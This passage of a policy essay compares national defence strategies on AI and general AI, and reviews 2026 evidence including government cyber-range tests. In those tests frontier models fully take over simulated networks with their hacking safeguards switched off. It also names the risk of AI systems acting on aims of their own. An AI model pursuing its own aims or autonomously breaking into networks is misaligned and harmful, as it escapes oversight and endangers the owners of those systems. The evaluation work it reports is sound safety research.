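Resilience Media reported that Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of the defence force, wants research to "fail fast, learn faster and adapt quickly". Short experiments suit AI because a model can be out of date within months, but they are less suited to finding out why an AI fails in rare situations, which can take years of testing.

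At the launch, Hammond agreed with the chief defence scientist, Tanya Monro, that the strategy was an evolution, not a revolution (Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, ADSTAR Summit* (2026)). He recalled that a government scientist was aboard running experiments on his first voyage in an Australian submarine. The strategy's language is also measured. It describes Australia's geographic advantages as "eroding" because weapons in the region have gained "range, speed, and sophistication" (quoted in AAP's *Drones, lasers, AI on wishlist for evolving battlefield*), a reason that applies to missiles at least as much as to AI.

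### Rules for the department's own AI

The department also adopted a Responsible AI Policy in 2025. According to Harvey, it requires a named officer to take personal responsibility for decisions and outcomes at each stage of an AI system's life. Staff must be able to trace how inputs lead to outputs, and to apply controls in proportion to the risk. New weapons must go through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires.

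Traceability will be difficult to enforce. If engineers use machine learning to work out which engine sounds belong to warships, and then put the result into a torpedo as fixed rules, an investigator could establish which rule made the torpedo attack a particular ship. It would be much harder to find out why the training produced that rule, or to decide which named officer should have noticed that it was wrong.

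Geomastery objects that the 2026 strategy has no doctrine on autonomous weapons and no framework for democratic accountability when machines shorten the time for decisions. The 2025 policy partly addresses this by assigning responsibility to individuals. But, as with Japan's AI Vision, an officer can be responsible for a decision without having had time to consider it. Harvey, who is more favourable to the government, also finds the doctrine for using AI in operations underdeveloped compared with the money going into it.

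*The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) website The Strategist, similarly warns that people under pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends, so their job shifts from weighing the evidence to confirming an answer. The article calls the Defence AI Centre, which the department established in 2024, a sensible foundation but predicts that governance will lag behind use. The government has identified AI literacy as a skill its forces will need. It is probably the cheapest protection against uncritical acceptance, because an operator who knows that a model performs badly in rough seas has a reason to question its recommendations there.

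### Underfunded or sound?

The most common criticism of the strategy is that its spending doesn't match its language. Modern Diplomacy's *Australia’s Defence Strategy Looks to the Past While Future Threats Go Unanswered* (2026) argues that the government recognises the importance of AI and autonomous systems but spends modestly on them compared with warships and armoured vehicles because it is attached to older ideas of war. The opposition's James Paterson was milder, telling SBS that the government had "belatedly acknowledged that modern warfare has changed". The Lowy Institute's magazine, The Interpreter, published an article titled *The 2026 National Defence Strategy delivers more of the same* (2026).

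Others thought continuity was a merit. One contributor to The Strategist's *NDS 2026*, a collection of ASPI analysts' views, argued that nobody could transform the armed forces within a two-year cycle. Harvey judged the new strategy "materially stronger" than the old one, mainly for its treatment of preparedness and national resilience (Harvey, in *2026 National Defence Strategy*). His main criticisms in that piece concerned deterrence and the balance of the force, not AI.

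As critics point out, spending on uncrewed systems has only kept pace with the programme as a whole, while the government's claims about AI have grown much bolder. But their comparison with warships is weaker evidence than they suggest, because software costs far less than a frigate and commercial companies have already paid for most of the research behind today's models. A country could therefore adopt AI well on a small budget, and heavy spending on drones would not guarantee good software.

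The practical obstacles Harvey lists are a better guide to whether Australia is serious about AI in defence. The country has few AI specialists, slow security clearances and no dedicated range for testing AI at operational scale, and it buys most of its specialised chips from abroad. A range and faster clearances would cost little compared with the submarines, and their absence would hold back AI projects however much money the government added.

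He also thinks the government has left a gap in its plans for self-reliance, which it defines as being able to defend Australia even when allies can offer only limited help. He argues that self-reliance in AI requires suitable training data, protection for that data and the models, and assured access to the systems. The 2026 war with Iran showed the danger of relying on a commercial supplier. Israeli defence officials concluded that they needed their own AI in case political events in San Francisco cut off a company's services. France has similar fears about American software.

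### What changed in two years

AI is far more prominent in Australian strategy than it was in 2024, when it appeared only in a list of AUKUS projects. The government now includes AI in its account of the threat, calls it the technology most likely to disrupt, and has made it a research priority, but Australia's results on the five tests have hardly changed.

General AI does not appear in the overviews of the strategy and the investment programme. The AI passages that Harvey and Geomastery discuss concern targeting, staff skills, Chinese weapons and research priorities, and none describes machines that match people at most intellectual work. On this evidence, the strategy doesn't pass the naming test.

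The prediction of disruption "in the coming years" is too vague to count as a dated forecast. Officials gave more precise time frames for other predictions. They expect China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, according to SLDinfo. They also expect the coming decade to bring more "fracture, rivalry and disorder", a phrase that Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's National Defence Strategy* quotes. A comparable forecast for AI might give a year by which officials expect software to plan and carry out a cyber attack on a defended network without human help.

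The test on planning assumptions comes closest to showing a change. If AI is altering the role of human decision making, as the government believes, commanders may no longer have the time that existing procedures allow. That could justify reorganising headquarters or deciding in advance what machines may do. But although AI made the threat look worse, it did not change the purpose of the forces. The government kept its strategy of denial and its eleven investment priorities, and it explained the push for self-reliance by the danger of conflict and the possible limits of allied support.

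Australia again does not meet the spending test, because even if all A$15 billion for uncrewed systems counted as AI spending, it would be less than a sixth of the lowest estimate of spending on undersea warfare.

The 2025 policy addresses the dangers of AI only in the department's own systems. The government's attention to Chinese research in AI and semiconductors is a start towards watching for a rival's lead, but it doesn't amount to a plan for what to do if that research succeeds. Geomastery criticises officials for setting out what they want from AI without confronting what enemies could do with it, such as running propaganda campaigns at almost no cost. The two-year cycle gives officials another chance in 2028, when Harvey wants sovereign AI to be a priority.

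## The four countries compared and checked against AI progress

The table puts the seven national papers through the five tests, in order of publication. It leaves out AMIAD, which is an agency.

| Paper | Names general AI? | Dates AI progress? | Changes an assumption because of AI? | Spends on the scale of main programmes? | Plans for AI's dangers or a rival's lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, review (2023) | No | No | No | No | No |
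| Canada, military AI strategy (2024) | Yes, to exclude it | No | No | No | Partly |
| Canada, defence policy (2024) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Australia, strategy (2024) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Japan, defence AI policy (2024) | No | No | No | No | No |
| France, national review (2025) | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Australia, strategy (2026) | Not in its overviews | No | No | No | No |

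Only one of the 35 results is a pass, and it comes from a passage in which Canadian officials put general AI outside the scope of their plan. Governments wrote about AI in much stronger terms in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, but the results hardly changed. Australia, Canada and France each gave up an important planning assumption in these papers because of long-range missiles, hostile states and doubts about American help, so caution about changing plans can't explain how little the results changed.

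### Why general AI is missing

Timing is a good excuse for the Australian review, which Smith and Houston finished before GPT-4 came out, but a poor one for the French review of July 2025, which lists OpenAI and DeepSeek among the dominant technology companies. Intelligence analysts in Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, had already seen the problem in May 2023, when they wrote a two-page inventory of AI risks that the Foreign Interference Commission (2024) later released. They saw a likelihood of unintended leaps in capability "leading to moments of strategic surprise", and warned that unequal AI capabilities could disrupt military doctrine. Canada's defence policy, published eleven months later, has no plan for either risk.

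Another explanation is that warships take so long to build that planners have some reason to ignore a technology that changes every few months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. At the faster rate, that length would grow more than thirtyfold between one Australian strategy and the next.

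Long cycles do not seem to explain the omission, because the papers cover other distant and uncertain subjects. French officials wrote about quantum computers and a climate four degrees warmer, and Canadian ministers wrote about Arctic shipping in 2050. Equipment with a long service life, such as Australia's submarines, is also a reason to look further ahead at AI.

Secrecy is harder to rule out as an explanation. A declassified study would support it, as would a new office with a vague remit and a large budget. The closest evidence is the Canadian inventory, which was for official use only until a public inquiry released it in September 2024. It shows that analysts can think about a subject that ministers leave out of a public paper. But the inventory was unclassified, and it lists risks without planning for them. The United States has more AI secrets to protect than any of the four countries,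 yet Congress publicly ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI, which shows that a government can name the subject while keeping its plans secret.

Australia, Canada and Japan may also be leaving general AI to the United States, but the public evidence for this is weak. Stronger evidence would be an agreement giving them the best American models in a crisis, or an official saying that Washington was watching the problem on their behalf. Mike Hughes, an analyst at ASPI, wrote in The Strategist that the American alliance gives Australia access to unique intelligence and technology, and Canada's AI strategy aims for parity with allies. Neither amounts to a promise of frontier models. Australia and Japan openly state that they rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, so they would have little reason to hide a similar reliance on American AI. This explanation doesn't work for France, which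 is trying to reduce its dependence on American technology.

There is more evidence that civilian offices have taken charge of the subject, at least in Canada. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five futures they considered for 2030:

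- AI stalls near its current level.
- AI falls short of AGI, but is powerful enough for widespread misuse and for people to drift out of decision making.
- Two or more states or companies control superintelligent AI and compete, with a risk of very fast wars.
- One of them controls it alone.
- Nobody controls it.

The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the whole range of possibilities, including AGI or something beyond it within five years. The workshop report doesn't necessarily reflect every participant's views. In February 2026 Policy Horizons Canada, the government's own foresight office, published four scenarios in *Foresight on AI*, meant to help officials question their assumptions about AI.

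This division of labour makes sense for regulation and treaties. It works less well for decisions about forces, because a foresight office can write a scenario in which submarines become easy to find but can't change the submarine order. If the arrangement worked, the defence papers would cite the civilian work and draw conclusions from it. France's review comes closest because it includes the country's institute for evaluating AI, but it gives the institute only a narrow job in cyber security.

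Finally, ministers may believe that change will be gradual. The best evidence would be a paper that predicted gradual change and gave reasons. Australia's 2024 forecast about integration comes closest, and Canada's AI strategy assumed that defence would always be a human endeavour. Cyber Daily's *Artificial intelligence a key area* (2026) describes Australia's science strategy of August 2026 as a ten-year blueprint, which would suit a technology that the government expects to develop steadily. None of these papers argues against rapid change. All four governments probably assumed gradual change without having to defend the assumption.

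### The case for calling it a planning failure

Jim Mitre, a vice president at the American research organisation RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced one morning that it had a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

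Mitre drew his testimony from a paper he had written with a colleague, Joel Predd, which sets out five problems:

- *Wonder weapons.* The first state to get AGI might gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyber attack that stops an enemy from retaliating.
- *Shifts in power.* AGI might change the economic and military balance between countries without producing any single weapon.
- *Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction.* It might guide people who lack the training to make a pathogen or a powerful cyber weapon.
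- *Artificial entities with agency.* AI systems might act on aims of their own.
- *Instability.* Governments might misjudge one another during the race and start a war, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.

The French review addresses some of these risks. It warns about France's rank and asks for a watch on AI-assisted biological weapons. Canada's proposed channels for discussing AI accidents would help a little with instability. None of the seven papers has a plan for a wonder weapon or for AI that acts on its own aims.

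Mitre's question is harder for a middle power. The American president could summon the company's executives, inspect the model and decide who may use it. The Australian prime minister might learn of the model from the news and would have to ask the US government for access, while Australian officials worked out which of the country's networks the model could break into. If the US government refused or delayed, Australia would need another plan.

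Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives another reason for middle powers to prepare. It predicts a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival close to dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyber attacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. Since every leading state would know this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance. The strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and for competing in chips and AI adoption.

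One weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a missile launch is easy to see, while an advance in AI may consist of a better training method on existing computers. A state could therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never close to succeeding. None of the four countries leads in AI, but Australia hosts American intelligence facilities, and Canada shares a power grid and an air defence command with the United States. Australia and Canada could suffer from a campaign of sabotage without having any say in it, and one would expect their defence strategies to discuss this risk.

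Research on middle powers reaches similar conclusions. In a 2025 study of how an AI race might develop, Amadori and colleagues found that these countries could neither win the race nor stop it alone. Their safety would depend on a superpower winning without a war, keeping control of its AI and then choosing to respect their sovereignty. The Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, argues that Canada should plan for AGI even though it won't build any itself, because a country in that position has every reason to shape the rules while it still can. The network also reports that more than thirty Canadian MPs and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority.

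The argument is persuasive mainly because preparation is cheap. RAND runs exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response. Any of the four governments could hold one in a day for less than the cost of a missile. They wouldn't need to think AGI likely to justify it, because, as Mitre and Predd argue in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces regardless of when a company reaches AGI.

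It is fair to criticise Canada's defence policy, the French review and Australia's 2024 strategy for leaving the subject out, because they were supposed to consider what could upset the balance of power. The same criticism would be unfair to the Australian review, which came too early, and to Japan's AI policy, because the subject doesn't belong in a plan for adopting software.

### Replies from the history of technology

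Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as slowly as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which takes longest. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, planners can watch adoption happen and adjust.

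Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the four governments less than it seems to, because they explicitly excluded military AI, which they thought involved classified capabilities and dynamics of its own.

Research on military innovation fills some of that gap. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that who benefits from a new way of fighting depends on what it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier in the First World War, but left its naval aircraft under air force control for most of the next two decades. The American and Japanese navies built their own air arms and overtook Britain. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding made the related argument that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, did most for the economies of countries that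 trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, even when other countries made the key inventions.

These findings support Australia's forecast that integration will matter most. They also suggest that Canada's concerns about data and careers were justified, and that France was right to send its AI experts to sea.

In the historical cases, people were slow to work out how to use carriers and electric motors. This may not hold for AI, because an AI agent can do some of that work itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to an old database. Much of the delay would still remain, because an agent can't give an admiral authority over another service's aircraft. The delay also varies by task. Putting AI into a frigate's combat system involves shipyards, safety tests and years of training, while a small hacking unit can start using a new model the day it arrives.

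The defenders in that contest are slower. The Strategist warned in May 2026 that Australia's logistics, command and secret communications systems contain old software that is hard to repair without interrupting operations. Slow adoption then helps the attacker. A planner who accepts the historical research should therefore expect gradual change in most of the armed forces and possibly very fast change in cyber operations.

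The two schools are closer than their titles suggest, because a scholar can believe that organisation usually decides who gains and still want governments to study the exception. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) appeared in a collection that Horowitz edited with Mitre, Predd and others.

### What happened to hacking in 2026

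The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyber attack by having it attack a simulated company network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to fully take over a network called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, but the network was small and weakly defended.

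The AI Security Institute (AISI) then spent five months on a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

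*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its networks before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

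Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that favoured the models: OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

For a defence ministry, the missing safeguards are the least reassuring of these, because a hostile state with its own model would switch safeguards off and one with a stolen copy would try to. In tests up to February 2026, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models at hacking by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the best models' more recent jumps. If they do, a criminal group with a few thousand dollars could soon have abilities that Canada's defence policy placed vaguely "in the near future".

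The absence of defenders matters more. A real military network should have people who notice strange logins and cut off the machines involved, and a model that spends fifteen hours exploring gives them time to do so. The setup error makes the result harder to interpret, because some runs might have taken longer or failed without it.

Results on real software are also less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

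This affects how to read OpenAI's "Critical" rating for hacking, which AISI said its results support. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the ability to plan and carry out an attack. Irregular's Elite results suggest that the most secure real systems still withstood attacks, at least from GPT-6 Astra.

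None of these tests measured a military effect. An attacker who gets into a network still has to do something useful there, at the right moment and before anyone notices. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems across Ukraine and beyond in the first hours of the February 2022 invasion, and Russia still failed to take Kyiv. Defenders can also use the same models. British government staff used frontier AI in weekly sessions to look for flaws in public government code, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026). DSIT and NCSC warned that simulated tests give only a limited understanding of real use.

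Even so, the results are relevant to current government spending. Australia plans to spend A$10–15 billion on Redspice, its signals intelligence and cyber programme, in the decade to 2035–36, up from A$6.4–8.4 billion in the 2024 plan. The Strategist reports that in the two years after the 2024 plan, Australia halved planned funding for hardening the defence department's own networks. The department also intends to adopt "zero trust", a design in which every user and machine must keep proving its identity, and this may achieve more than the old spending did. But ministers made this choice before any AI model had beaten a hardened network without help, so it would be worth reviewing.

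### Faster progress at one company

Hacking results show what models can do now, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how fast they are improving. Staff at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

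The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

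If the estimate that AI progress has doubled in speed is right and applies to the whole industry, Australia's two-year review cycle now covers as much progress as four years did before. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the cycle covers as much as a little under three years did. But the estimate concerns one company and tasks with clear answers, unlike commanding a brigade. A model could improve twice as fast at programming without becoming much better at judging what an enemy intends.

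METR's difficulty in making its estimate may matter as much to defence planners as the estimate itself. Anthropic had invited the evaluators in, but they remained uncertain about what they saw, and the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Two weeks later, in a METR update on public models titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. An Australian or Japanese intelligence analyst judging a Chinese laboratory from outside would have far less evidence, so a government that plans to wait for clear warning of a rival's lead may not get it.

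The 2026 evidence shows rapid progress in AI hacking. Within eight months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to twelve in twelve on a hardened one. AI's effects on war remain largely unmeasured, and historical research gives some reason to expect them to lag behind progress in AI. A defence ministry can still reasonably bet that AI will change war gradually, but it can no longer justify that bet by assuming that AI itself will improve slowly.

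### What the ministries have said

None of the four defence ministries appears to have responded publicly to either the AISI or the METR findings by 5 December. AISI had published its results only four days earlier, but METR's had been out for a month. Constantin reports that Britain's NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience straight away.

Earlier statements were more general. In an August speech, Australia's chief of the defence force said that new technologies had transformed the battlefield in recent years and eroded the protection of distance (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). He mentioned long-range strike, uncrewed systems and the "borderless nature" of space and cyberspace. That month, Japan requested funding to detect cyber attacks that use frontier AI. This was more specific than anything the other three countries had announced, though it came before the Zero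 Energy tests.

Japan also has the first chance to respond in a full strategy, if its new security documents come out this month as expected.
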